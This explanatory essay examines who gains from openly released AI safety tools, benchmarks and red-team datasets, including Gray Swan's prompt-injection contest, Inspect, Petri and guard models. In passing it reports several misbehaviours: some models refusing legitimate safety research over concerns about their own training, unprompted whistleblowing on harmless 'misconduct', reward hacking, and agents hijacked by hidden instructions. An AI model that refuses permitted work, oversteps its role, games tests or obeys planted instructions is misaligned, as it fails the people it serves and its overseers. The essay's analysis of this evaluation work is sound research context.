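# Who benefits when AI safety tools, evaluations and red-team datasets are released openly

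## What is released openly, and what counts as benefiting from it?

AI companies, government institutes and universities publish much of what they use to study and test AI models. This includes software for looking inside a neural network, programs that run tests, the tests themselves, collections of hostile prompts, and small models that filter harmful text. An open release is the publication of code, data or model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) that outsiders may download and use under a stated licence. Most of this material is free, but it is harder to say who benefits most from it. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models on large budgets, can download the same files as small developers, which are the companies, university groups and non-profits that train or adapt models with far less staff and computing power.

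In March 2026 the security company Gray Swan AI published the results of a public contest in attacking AI agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts. Participants hid instructions in an email, a web page or a code file, hoping that an agent would read them, do something its user did not want, and leave no sign of it in its answer. The attacks worked 8,648 times, and each of the 13 models was vulnerable to some of them.

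Gray Swan released the material in tiers. Anyone can download the test kit, which omits the attack texts, and a separate set of 95 successful attacks on Qwen, an open-weight model (one whose parameters outsiders can download and run) from the Chinese company Alibaba. None of the 95 worked on a closed model. Each partner laboratory gets the full attack data on its own models and on the open-weight ones. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government testing bodies, get everything.

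A frontier developer in the partnership can train against every attack that fooled its own model. A small developer gets the kit and 95 example attacks, and must write more itself or ask Gray Swan for a test on the larger benchmark of 2,679. University researchers are in the same position, while government testers are in a much better one. Security firms can study the kit for their own services. Criminals can read the 95 attacks and try them on products built on Qwen. People who let an agent read their email benefit if any of this makes the agent harder to fool.

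### Five kinds of artefact

An interpretability library is software for examining and altering the internal activity of a neural network. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 supplies such tools for every size of the company's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They include sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that a person can often name, such as one that responds to scam emails. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that making the set involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. Users don't have to repeat that work, and they can try a demonstration in a web browser on the website Neuronpedia. Original research takes the Gemma weights, a processor that can hold them and someone who can program. Because each autoencoder is fitted to a particular model, a small developer with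 a different model can copy the method but has to pay for the training again.

Developers use an evaluation framework to build, run and score evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. UK AISI's Inspect is one such framework, and its companion collection, Inspect Evals, supplies ready-made tests. The stated requirements are modest. UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) recommends about 100 gigabytes of disk and, for some tests, up to 32 gigabytes of memory. The user also needs a model, or a paid API key for someone else's. Serious work takes more. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* lists a place to run untrusted code, a way to audit calls to model providers, and the computing to host models, and says that every team attempting serious evaluation develops much of this from scratch.

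A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, meant to measure unsafe behaviour or dangerous capability. AgentDojo, from ETH Zurich, for example, tests whether instructions hidden in the data an agent reads can hijack it. Running a benchmark requires access to a model and, quite often, time to get the code working. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined 31 safety benchmarks from the two years after ChatGPT's launch and tried to run their code on a server with four high-end processors, allowing up to four hours for each repository. Only 39% ran without changes, and 16% had flawless installation guides. If teams repair the same fault differently, their scores are no longer strictly comparable. Repairs are also a greater burden for small teams, because a job that a large laboratory can give to an engineer may take up a two-person team's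 week.

The 95 Qwen attacks form a small adversarial dataset, a collection of prompts or conversations written to provoke unsafe behaviour. The user has to supply a model to attack and a way of judging its answers. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that elicit the harmful response sought. In Gray Swan's contest it ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such datasets are commonly used in red-teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its failures before others do. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 practitioners, ten of whom reused existing datasets and benchmarks, mainly to create new attack sets, train models and support evaluation.

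Training on a dataset can make it less useful for evaluation. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies, in a model's training data, and a contaminated model may score well because it was trained on the questions. Some developers may include test items on purpose, while others may have included them by accident when scraping the web.

Finally, a guard model is a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and flags or blocks harmful ones. The French company Mistral AI released one in August 2026. According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, it has 3 billion parameters, carries the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and runs on a single 16-gigabyte graphics card. The user writes a yes-or-no question in plain language and the model returns a score for the text or image, so the user must already know what to forbid. In *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing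 Open Safety Models*, Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) tell buyers to ask how accurate a model is on their own policy, what it costs at their scale, how fast it is and how easily they can steer it.

A tool can be free to use without being openly released. OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse material, announced in November 2026, is free, but organisations have to apply for it. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), they need a way to review flagged content and report it to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children to be approved. ROOST, a non-profit, offers free software that does both.

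### Free to copy, costly to keep working

Economists call a good non-rival when one person's use leaves as much for everyone else, and non-excludable when nobody can stop others from using it. A published test is almost perfectly non-rival, because one more download takes nothing from other users. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) argue in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that frontier models are nevertheless "impure public goods", because they are useless without private computing and energy. They compare these models to a library with free books but a catalogue so large that readers must hire a guide. Among safety tools, the comparison fits a research suite for a 27-billion-parameter model well, but hardly fits a guard model that runs on one graphics card. To turn a free tool into a result, a firm needs staff, computing, data and customers of its own, which are called complementary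 assets.

Maintainers' time, unlike code, can't serve everyone at once. The software that tests depend on keeps changing, and version 4.0.0 of one widely used Hugging Face library stopped some evaluations from working. That example comes from Manifund's *Inspect Evals*, an autumn 2025 funding appeal by the maintainers of an evaluation collection whose users included UK AISI, CAISI and the research organisations METR and RAND. The maintainers had requested money for three full-time posts, received enough for 1.2, and sought $50,000 to cover the shortfall. They also tried to keep some capacity spare for urgent requests from high-profile users, so a free resource can still serve some people faster than others. By November 2026 the project accepted code only from contributors it had approved in advance. In Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using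 Sparse Autoencoders*, Neuronpedia's founder described a similar shortage of time, working more than 70 hours a week and doing every job alone, from programming to finding grants.

A test can also become less useful. If one developer trains on its items, everyone else can still copy the file, but that developer's score is less informative to anyone who reads it. Attacks also become outdated. Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers who adapt to a defence can get past it even when its makers had reported an attack success rate of zero, so they hope to run new contest rounds every quarter.

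### Saving money, making models safer, looking good

Savings are the easiest benefit to show. Mistral AI had to collect less data for its guard model because it trained the model partly on public safety datasets, after converting their conflicting labels into one format. A researcher who downloads Gemma Scope 2 doesn't have to store the 110 petabytes of data needed to produce it. But a firm has no obligation to spend what it saves on safety.

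It is harder to establish whether a model has become safer. A falling attack success rate is not enough, because a model that refuses every request scores zero. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) also counts the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure.

Publishers can also gain in reputation. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, observe that where regulation is missing or unsettled, reputational risk often remains a key motive for safety work. Giving tools away can also help a company's case in politics. In July 2026 more than 40 technology companies, led by the chipmaker NVIDIA, formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop open-source tools for cyber defence. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia leads new Open Secure AI Alliance to build shared cybersecurity defenses*, reports that the companies were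 also opposing calls to restrict open models. Some prominent companies did not join, according to the headline of Muncaster (2026), *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*. Mistral AI presented its guard model as the work of a founding member. These motives don't make the tools worse, but they mean a publisher can benefit from a release that hardly anyone uses. Many releases have seen little use. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, cite a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which only 12 had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024.

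A free tool can make a developer's model safer and still leave it further behind a competitor's. Suppose a small developer's model fails against 40% of a set of attacks and a frontier developer's against 10%, and the tool lowers those figures to 30% and 2%. Both models are safer, and the gap narrows from 30 percentage points to 28, but the small developer's model goes from failing four times as often as the frontier developer's to fifteen times as often. Anyone who claims that a tool closed or widened the gap therefore has to say whether they mean the difference or the ratio.

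Safety parity is the point at which a small developer's model performs as safely as a frontier developer's on the same valid test. A test is valid only if it measures behaviour rather than memory of the items. Current same-test comparisons show wide differences between models. On 1,849 prompts asking for help with cyberattacks, Oathout and colleagues found that the leading open-weight model produced a violation 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model stayed under 16% and the best two under 1%. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, also reports that open-weight models did worst when they acted as autonomous agents. However, these figures are weak evidence about developer size, because they compare open-weight models with closed ones, and large developers such as Alibaba and Meta also publish weights.

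### Who stands to gain

Frontier developers benefit when other people find faults in their models and write tests that the developers would otherwise have to pay for. Small developers get things they could not have built themselves. For example, *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) is written for teams that have just launched an internal chatbot on an open-weight model, and shows them how to use NVIDIA's free vulnerability scanner.

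Outside evaluators and governments gain some independence from the companies they check. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, name regulators and civil society among those who can examine a model once its weights are public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that when developers also share evaluation tools, code and documentation, they help researchers and downstream developers understand and adapt the model.

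For security vendors, a free tool can be a competitor, a component or a way to reach customers. Red Hat, which published Aracan's guide, sells its own AI platform. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists ten open-source tools and six commercial ones. Microsoft and Tencent make two of the open-source tools, and a third, Promptfoo, is now part of OpenAI.

Attackers benefit when defenders publish carelessly. Chu and colleagues found benchmark repositories that display successful jailbreak responses (answers from a model that someone has tricked into ignoring its rules) with no warning or access control. But François and colleagues quote the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which describes a general consensus that open security tools help defenders more than adversaries, many of whom would get the tools anyway. That reasoning seems stronger for a scanner, which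 takes some skill to use, than for a list of prompts that already work. The public benefits only indirectly, through models that behave better, and in Britain it has also paid for part of the work through UK AISI.

### Three rival answers

There are three competing accounts of the overall effect. All three can be partly true, since an interpretability library might favour large laboratories while a guard model favours small ones. The dispute is therefore about which effect is largest.

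Tan and colleagues give reasons to think that open release mainly strengthens large laboratories. They describe "closed-source co-optation", in which volunteers contribute evaluations, datasets and tools whose value often goes to firms that train closed models. Those firms have the engineers to adopt a new tool quickly and the computing power to act on its results. The extreme case is capture, in which a shared resource comes to serve mainly one group, through control, unequal access or unreturned profit. Evidence of capture would include a safety gap that widens after a release, priority access for large firms, or a record of firms that take a great deal and return little code, data or money. Heavy use by frontier developers would not prove capture, because everyone else might be using the tool just as heavily.

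UK AISI is optimistic that sharing its methods "lowers the barrier for others". There is a good argument for this view. Frontier developers would have built their own tools anyway, so free tools make the most difference to developers that had none. Download counts cannot confirm this, but a small developer's model approaching the frontier ones on a held-out test that developers have never seen would. The improvement should also be larger in teams that used the tool than in similar teams that did not, because a small developer's model may get safer simply by starting from a better open-weight model.

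A pessimistic view is that publishing safety tests mainly enables gaming. A developer can train on the test items, or on thousands of near copies, and advertise a good score for a model that is no safer. This can happen without dishonesty. A team that repeatedly tunes its model against the same public prompts can drift into benchmark overfitting, where the model improves on the items or style of a test but not on new cases of the same problem. Scores that rise on published items but stay flat on fresh ones written to the same specification would be strong evidence of this. If the model also resists the fresh attacks, the charge of gaming fails and the public test has served its purpose.

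## When does a free tool help small developers catch up?

A free tool spares a developer the cost of building it. If that cost was the only obstacle, an open release lets a small developer start testing. But if the developer also lacks the money to run the tool, or staff who can act on the results, the release helps only frontier developers, who would have tested anyway and now do it more cheaply.

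### A worked example

Suppose a developer runs a safety test only if the test's value to the developer, V, exceeds its cost. That value might come from fewer public failures, or from customers who ask for evidence of safety. If the test costs B to build and R to run, the developer tests when V > B + R. The figures that follow are invented and in thousands of dollars.

Building the test costs each developer 300. A large developer with V = 5,000 and R = 1,000 spends 1,300 and has a net gain of 3,700. A small developer with V = 100 and R = 60 would have to spend 360 for a benefit of 100, so it doesn't test.

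Then someone releases the test openly and B falls to zero. The small developer can now spend 60 to get 100, so it starts testing and gains 40. The large developer would have tested anyway and saves 300. If running the test costs the small developer 150 instead of 60, it still doesn't test, and only the large developer gains.

| Developer | V | R | Tests before release | Tests after release | Financial gain |
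|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5,000 | 1,000 | Yes | Yes | 300 |
| Small, low running cost | 100 | 60 | No | Yes | 40 |
| Small, high running cost | 100 | 150 | No | No | 0 |

When the running cost is low, the large developer gains more than seven times as much money as the small one. But only the small developer changes its behaviour, so any direct gain in safety comes from that change. Whether open release appears to favour large or small developers therefore depends on whether one counts savings or newly tested models.

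In this model, a developer's financial gain is V − R, but never less than zero or more than B. A developer that would have tested anyway gets the full B, so a small developer can't gain more money from the release than a large one. The release changes behaviour only when V is greater than R but no greater than B + R.

The large developer's 300 is a windfall. It doesn't change the value or cost of running one more test, so it gives the developer no new reason to test more. If the developer spends the money on safety anyway, the gap between the two developers could widen.

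V also leaves out harm to people who aren't customers. Suppose the small developer with the high running cost has a model that could injure outsiders, and testing it would be worth 80 to them. The test would then be worth 180 in total and cost 150, but the developer would decline because it gets only 100 of the benefit. Free code doesn't change that decision, but a grant of slightly more than 50 would. The 300 that the large developer saved would pay for five such grants.

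### What a download leaves out

R covers more than computing. Joel on Software's *Strategy Letter V* (2002), an essay on why companies pay for open-source software, points out that adopting a free program still takes time to set it up, retrain people and convert existing work.

In *Profiting from technological innovation*, Teece (1986) asked why companies often earn little from their inventions. He answered that when an invention is easy to copy, the profits may go to the owners of complementary assets, such as factories or a sales force. The revised version, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, opens with the British company EMI, which brought its CAT scanner to the United States in 1973. EMI lost the lead to later entrants within six years and had left the business by the eighth year.

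An open licence makes a safety tool very easy to copy. On Teece's reasoning, the advantage should pass to whoever has the best complementary assets. The argument doesn't transfer perfectly, because Teece was explaining who profits from selling an invention, whereas a developer that uses a free test is selling something else. But his distinction between types of asset is useful. Generic assets serve many purposes, and a firm can usually hire them. Specialised assets depend on the invention, or it depends on them, and cospecialised assets and the invention depend on each other. Rented processors are generic, so a grant can make up for a lack of them, but records of how customers use a product are much harder to buy.

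In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor system prompts (the standing instructions a product gives its model), tool definitions and codebases from real use. The resulting tests passed for real use 32.8% of the time on average, up from 4.6%. A company with a popular coding product already has this kind of material, while a newcomer has to assemble it. However, the more realistic tests did not significantly change how often the models cheated on their tasks, so it isn't clear how much the material is worth.

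Knowledge is even harder to hire. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows, so research spending produces new knowledge and also helps the firm use other people's. New staff and consultants are only a partial substitute, because much of the relevant knowledge concerns the firm's own routines and takes time to learn. In a fast-moving field, a firm that stops investing may suffer what they call "lockout", where it no longer knows enough to see which developments matter and catching up gets more expensive.

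Developers who use Petri, a free auditing tool that Anthropic first built, have to know which of its scores to trust. In Petri, one model tests another in simulated conversations, and a third scores the transcripts on 38 dimensions. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) compares Petri's scores for ordinary versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models with those for versions modified to stop them refusing harmful requests. The score for "concerning" behaviour separated the two groups almost perfectly, but the score for bizarre behaviour was no better than chance at two of the three model sizes. Thirteen of the 38 dimensions never registered anything, and only 14 responded to differences in safety or model size.

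But some tools are much easier to use than others. Cohen and Levinthal accept that a firm's own research doesn't help it absorb outside knowledge that it can use without special expertise. A guard model that answers a yes-or-no question comes fairly close to needing no expertise, but an interpretability library doesn't. A small developer also doesn't always need the most expensive models. *When No Benchmark Exists* got its near-perfect separation even with a 35-billion-parameter open-weight model as both auditor and judge. That was an easy case, though, because a model that has lost its refusals is much easier to spot than one that misbehaves occasionally.

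Good packaging would help small developers most, but volunteers have weak reasons to provide it. Lerner and Tirole (2002), in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, argue that programmers contribute partly to show their skill to peers and employers. They can show more skill by solving difficult technical problems than by providing technical support or building an easy interface, so open-source software tends to suit sophisticated users. This may partly explain why most of the safety benchmarks Chu and colleagues tried needed repairs before they would run.

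### Why companies give tools away

Lerner and Tirole argue that a company profits from releasing its code only if the release raises its profits on something else it sells by more than it could have earned from the code itself. They therefore expect firms to be tempted to release code when they are too small to compete in a market or are losing in it.

*Strategy Letter V* calls this strategy commoditising a product's complements. A complement is something people buy with the product, as they buy petrol with cars. When a complement gets cheaper, demand for the product rises. Netscape, for example, gave away its web browser in 1994 to sell more server software. *Laws of Tech* suggests that Joel Spolsky, who wrote the essay, probably took the idea from *Information Rules*, a 1999 book by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian.

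A frontier developer can easily meet the second condition. It sells access to models, so it gives up little revenue when it publishes an audit tool. The tool may even bring in some business. *Inspect Petri*, the manual from Meridian Labs, which now develops Petri with UK AISI, gives a sample command with one Claude model as auditor, another as judge and an OpenAI model as target. Anyone who runs it unchanged pays Anthropic and OpenAI. This income can't be much of a motive, though, since 10,000 audits a year at $1,000 each would bring in $10 million, split between several companies. Anthropic says it shares Petri so that other developers can benefit from its alignment work. It also uses Petri on its own models, so it gains if outsiders improve the tool.

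The same economics predicts that maintenance will be underfunded. Lerner and Tirole expect a company's support for shared software to stay limited, because the company gets only part of the benefit, unless the beneficiaries form a consortium. Inspect Evals, whose maintainers are underfunded, seems to be an example. Small developers may suffer most when maintenance lapses, because they have more difficulty staffing repairs.

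### What it costs to run an evaluation

Published costs for testing agents range from a few dollars to tens of thousands. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, a little under $2 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of roughly $800 to evaluate one agent on eight benchmarks.

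The cost of running an evaluation depends heavily on the test. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports a cost of several hundred dollars for one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, and over $2,200 for the most expensive model on the multimodal version. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, one run of the general-assistant test GAIA can cost from $7.80 to $2,829. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate 20 research papers, costs about $9,500. Because agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, a careful tester repeats the runs. Eight repetitions would raise the cost of one leaderboard from $40,000 to about $320,000.

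Most of these tests measure capability. A safety benchmark of single questions should cost far less, because the model answers each one only once. Petri is more like an agent test, since its conversations last up to 30 turns by default. For each target model in *Petri 2.0* (2026), Anthropic ran 181 scenarios with two different auditors, which produced 362 transcripts. Three judges scored every transcript, for 1,086 scores. Anthropic doesn't state the cost, but it can be roughly estimated.

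Model providers charge by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. *TraceBench* (2026) lists August 2026 prices per million input tokens of $5 for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, $2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and $0.30 for the Chinese model MiniMax M2.7. Input that a model has recently processed costs much less to reuse, and output costs four to six times as much as new input.

Assume that every conversation lasts 30 turns and each turn adds 1,000 tokens, half from the auditor and half from the target. The final transcript is 30,000 tokens long, but both models reread the conversation at each turn, so each reads 465,000 tokens in total, 435,000 of them at the cheaper rate. Assume also that each judge reads the transcript plus 10,000 tokens of scoring instructions and writes 5,000 tokens. The costs below are for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 as auditors, and those two plus Gemini 3.1 Pro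 as judges.

| Part of the audit | Estimated cost for 362 transcripts |
|---|---|
| Two auditors | $282 |
| Three judges | $295 |
| Target, at MiniMax M2.7 prices | $19 |
| Target, at GPT-5.5 prices | $296 |

The total is about $600 for a cheap target and $870 for an expensive one. If each turn adds 3,000 tokens instead, the total is between $1,500 and $2,300. Using more expensive models would raise it further, as would letting the auditor go back and try a different approach, which Petri allows. A full audit therefore probably costs between several hundred and a few thousand dollars in model fees. Meridian Labs warns of "a non-trivial API spend" in its manual, which describes a simpler set-up with one auditor and one judge.

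These fees are small next to the $60,000 that the small developer paid to run its test in the worked example. A student might struggle to pay them, but a company with even one engineer could afford an occasional audit. Staff time is likely to cost more. One person spending five minutes on each of the 362 transcripts would need about 30 hours, which at an assumed $100 an hour comes to $3,000, several times the lower estimate for the model fees. A developer can rely on the judges' scores instead, but Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* advises users to check first whether the audit itself failed, because they could otherwise mistake the flaws of a low-quality audit for facts about the target.

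Developers can also run only part of a test. The Hugging Face article reports that older question-and-answer benchmarks can rank models in nearly the same order with 100 to 200 times less computing. For agent benchmarks, the reduction is only 2 to 3.5 times. A small developer can instead pick the scenarios that fit its product. For one set of experiments, *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) uses only the 12 Petri scenarios best suited to a coding agent. With two auditors and three judges, 12 scenarios would cost roughly $40 to $60 under the shorter-conversation assumptions above.

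A random sample is riskier. For their main experiments, the same researchers drew 50 scenarios at random from 149 usable ones to save money. That is reasonable for comparing averages, but if only one of the 149 exposes a particular fault, a sample of 50 will miss it about two times in three. Limits on computing can also mislead developers. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that agents' measured capability changes when testers raise the agents' computing limit. A developer that can afford only short runs may therefore underestimate what its model can do.

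### Paying for the repair

A test makes a model safer only if someone acts on the result. If repairs cost F and testing is worthwhile only because it leads to repairs, a developer with free access to the tool needs V to exceed R + F. The small developer, with V = 100 and R = 60, can spend at most 40 on repairs before losing money, while the large developer can spend up to 4,000.

Some repairs take few resources, such as rewriting the system prompt or putting a free guard model in front of the product. Retraining is more demanding because it requires suitable examples, computing power and someone who understands why the model failed. A company that rents its model from another firm may be unable to retrain it at all. After any repair, the developer has to test again to check that the fault is gone and that the model hasn't started refusing legitimate requests. Five rounds of the Petri audit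 would cost $3,000 to $4,400 in model fees under the shorter-conversation assumptions, and would take about 150 hours of reading.

Small developers can avoid part of this work if the company that supplies their model does it. When the maker of an open-weight model uses a free tool to find a fault in the model and then repairs it, everyone who builds on the next version can inherit the repair. A small developer may therefore benefit from a tool it has never run. But it then relies on the supplier to look for the faults that matter in the developer's product, and the supplier may not know what that product is.

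## Who uses open evaluation software?

Most documented users of open evaluation software are government institutes and non-profit evaluators, though they include at least one frontier developer. Small developers hardly appear, but that may partly reflect which organisations write about the software they use. A list of users shows who thought a tool was worth running, not everyone who benefits from it. A small developer can gain from a tool that its supplier runs, even if it doesn't run the tool itself.

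### How a test runs in Inspect

UK AISI released Inspect in May 2024. A researcher builds a test in Inspect by supplying a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is usually a table in which each row holds a prompt and either the right answer or instructions for grading. The solver gets an answer from the model. It might send the prompt once, or run an agent that uses tools over many turns. The scorer grades the answer.

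UK AISI and Meridian Labs' *Inspect*, the framework's manual, includes an example that tests security advice. One question is how to store passwords for a login system, and the expected answer is a strong hashing algorithm with salt, such as Argon2 or bcrypt. A correct answer could be worded in many ways, so the scorer uses a model to judge whether the response matches. By default, the model under test grades its own answers, and anyone who wants an independent grader has to name one in the command.

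Other tests give the model a task, such as a capture-the-flag exercise in which an agent searches a Linux machine for a hidden string of text. The scorer checks whether the string appears in the agent's answer. The agent writes and runs its own commands, which could damage the tester's computer, so Inspect can run them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that the tester can delete afterwards. The tester can also cap the number of messages, since a stuck agent may otherwise keep running at the tester's expense.

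Inspect logs the prompts, answers, tool calls and scores from each run. An agent can score zero because the exercise is too hard or because one of its tools doesn't work, and a tester can read the log to find out which.

### Tests run by other models

With Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, a researcher describes a situation to test in a plain-language "seed instruction" and doesn't need a fixed set of prompts. An auditor model plans a scenario from the instruction, writes the target model's system prompt, sends it messages as the user, and invents tools and their outputs. A judge model then scores the transcripts, which helps the researcher find and read the worst ones.

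Anthropic used Petri to study when models report wrongdoing without permission. The auditor placed each target in a fictional company, gave it a routine job such as summarising documents, and put evidence of misconduct deep in the files. Some models tried to report the company even when the supposed misconduct was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. A researcher building this test by hand would have to write the emails, documents and tools. Anthropic says trying a new idea in Petri takes only minutes of hands-on work.

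Petri is for finding problems, and Bloom, a second Anthropic tool, measures how common they are (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). In four stages, a model works out from the user's description what a behaviour would look like, writes many scenarios that might provoke it, runs them against the target, and scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

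The choice of judge model matters a good deal. On 40 transcripts that people had also scored, Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with them fairly closely (a rank correlation of 0.86). But Gupta and colleagues had refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of Claude models, and they found two cheaper OpenAI models, one of them open-weight, less suitable. A small developer who picks a cheaper judge may therefore get less reliable scores.

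### Users who have named themselves

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had run tens of thousands of test samples on its own framework. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains why the organisation replaced that framework with Inspect after a three-month trial. Apollo worried about losing control over design decisions, waiting longer for new features and spending weeks converting old tests. But it expected Inspect to gain features that would take Apollo months to build, and it had found it painful to convert tests into whatever framework a partner used. Inspect's developers also answered questions within hours and often added a feature the morning after Apollo asked for it.

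METR, which studies whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, made the same move. METR's *Vivaria*, the documentation for its earlier tool, recommends Inspect for new projects. METR has also built a platform on top of Inspect, described in METR's *Hawk*. Hawk runs Inspect evaluations on rented cloud computers and collects the results in a database. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses Inspect for the benchmarks it runs itself. Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) says the group also drew on code from Inspect Evals.

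Like the large developer in the worked example, all three organisations were already testing models, so the free framework only saved them work. Apollo and METR had built their own frameworks before they switched, so it saves them the work of maintaining those and adding features.

Government use goes beyond Britain. A UK AISI engineer says that the US agency CAISI based its version of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, on the public code in Inspect Evals. UK AISI reports that other government institutions use Inspect and its sandboxes, but doesn't name them.

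Anthropic, which gives the clearest account among frontier developers, has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evidence on the others is second-hand. Husain (2025), in *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*, reports a talk by JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, and lists Anthropic, DeepMind and the makers of Grok among its adopters. Allaire is in a good position to know, but the report isn't a statement from the companies and doesn't specify which tests they run.

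The most detailed outside use of Petri is *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, in which Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether a model working as a coding assistant inside an AI laboratory would sabotage safety research. They built software around Petri to imitate that setting, then varied the purpose of the research, the kind of task, how much freedom the model had, and whether the work threatened to replace it. They found no confirmed sabotage in four frontier models, though they tested a limited range of scenarios and models can sometimes recognise a test.

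Using a tool Anthropic had given away, the publicly funded team also found, without looking for it, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help with safety research, citing concerns such as involvement in their own training. This is useful for Anthropic to know, because the company can't easily use a model for safety research if it keeps refusing.

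### Few small developers on record

UK AISI names Apollo and METR as users of Inspect. When Anthropic released Petri, it named its own research fellows, UK AISI, and scholars from MATS (a programme that trains AI safety researchers) as users. Storyboard18's *Anthropic launches Bloom to study real-world AI behaviour* (2025) mentions early users of Bloom who were studying jailbreaks, but doesn't identify them.

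The supporting statements for Inspect Evals are similar. Arcadia Impact, the London organisation that maintained the collection in 2025, published every statement it received for its funding appeal. Five came from UK AISI staff and three from people who had contributed code. One contributor worked at the software company Cloudera and another was an intern at Amazon's cloud business, but both described what it was like to contribute, and neither mentioned testing an employer's models.

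None of these accounts mentions a small developer that tested a model with Inspect, Petri or Bloom before releasing it. There may well be some that went unreported, because Inspect's licence doesn't require users to register, a company with five employees has little reason to announce which test software it uses, and publishers prefer to list well-known users. Husain's article came out of a course on evaluating language models, so Inspect has at least reached people outside the specialist institutes. But a good safety result helps to sell a model, so if many small developers were running these tests, at least a few would probably have published their scores and how they got them.

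### What stars and downloads count

Red-teaming tools may reach more small companies because some are easier to start using. NVIDIA's garak sends a model prompts that try to jailbreak it or make it leak information. Teams can run it on hardware they already own, according to Aracan's guide. Microsoft's PyRIT suits a security team that can write its own attacks in Python and run them over several turns. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard attacks agents and scans the software around them for known security flaws. Its web interface has no login, so strangers could use it if a team puts it on the public internet, according to a warning from Tencent's project cited by Agent Security Index.

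The usual evidence of popularity is the number of stars on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. These were the counts on 9 November 2026:

| Tool | Publisher | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA | 9,967 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Tencent | 7,447 |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | 4,777 |
| Inspect | UK AISI | 3,209 |

Star counts are a poor measure of use, because anyone with an account can star a tool without running it and many users never star the tools they run. garak has about three times as many stars as Inspect, and METR's page for Hawk shows only 52, yet METR builds its evaluations around Inspect and wrote Hawk to run them. Inspect's count has grown by about 150% since August 2025, when it had 1,281 stars according to Ecosyste.ms, but the count doesn't separate students from frontier developers.

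Downloads are slightly better evidence, because they show that a computer has fetched the software. But one company's build system may fetch a new copy every time a programmer changes the code, producing thousands of downloads a month. Another company may download the tool once and share that copy with 500 engineers. Download totals also include downloads by attackers.

Even a complete list of users would not show what they did with the results. A team may run garak on its chatbot, find that a quarter of the attacks work, and release the chatbot anyway.

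Contributor numbers are better evidence of serious use, because people who fix a bug have probably run the software. UK AISI counts more than 240 contributors to Inspect. Maintainers can learn even more by asking users.

### Users repeat the quality checks

In June 2025, Arcadia Impact interviewed more than a dozen researchers and engineers, including some from Apollo, UK AISI, Epoch AI, Cambridge and Oxford. In September it collected detailed feedback on Inspect Evals from six UK AISI employees and two from CAISI. Users didn't fully trust the implementations, so they ran their own quality checks before relying on them. Some faults crashed an evaluation, but others produced no visible error. A wrongly configured tool can make a capable model look weak, while undetected reward hacking, in which a model scores points without doing the task properly, makes it look stronger than it is.

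UK AISI started Inspect Evals because separate organisations were each writing their own versions of the same benchmarks. They can now share the code, but if they don't trust it, each still checks it separately, which partly defeats the purpose of sharing.

Some faults are visible only in the transcripts. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, reports three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a Cybench exercise by finding the solution online. Evaluation software can work as intended and still credit a model with a skill it didn't use.

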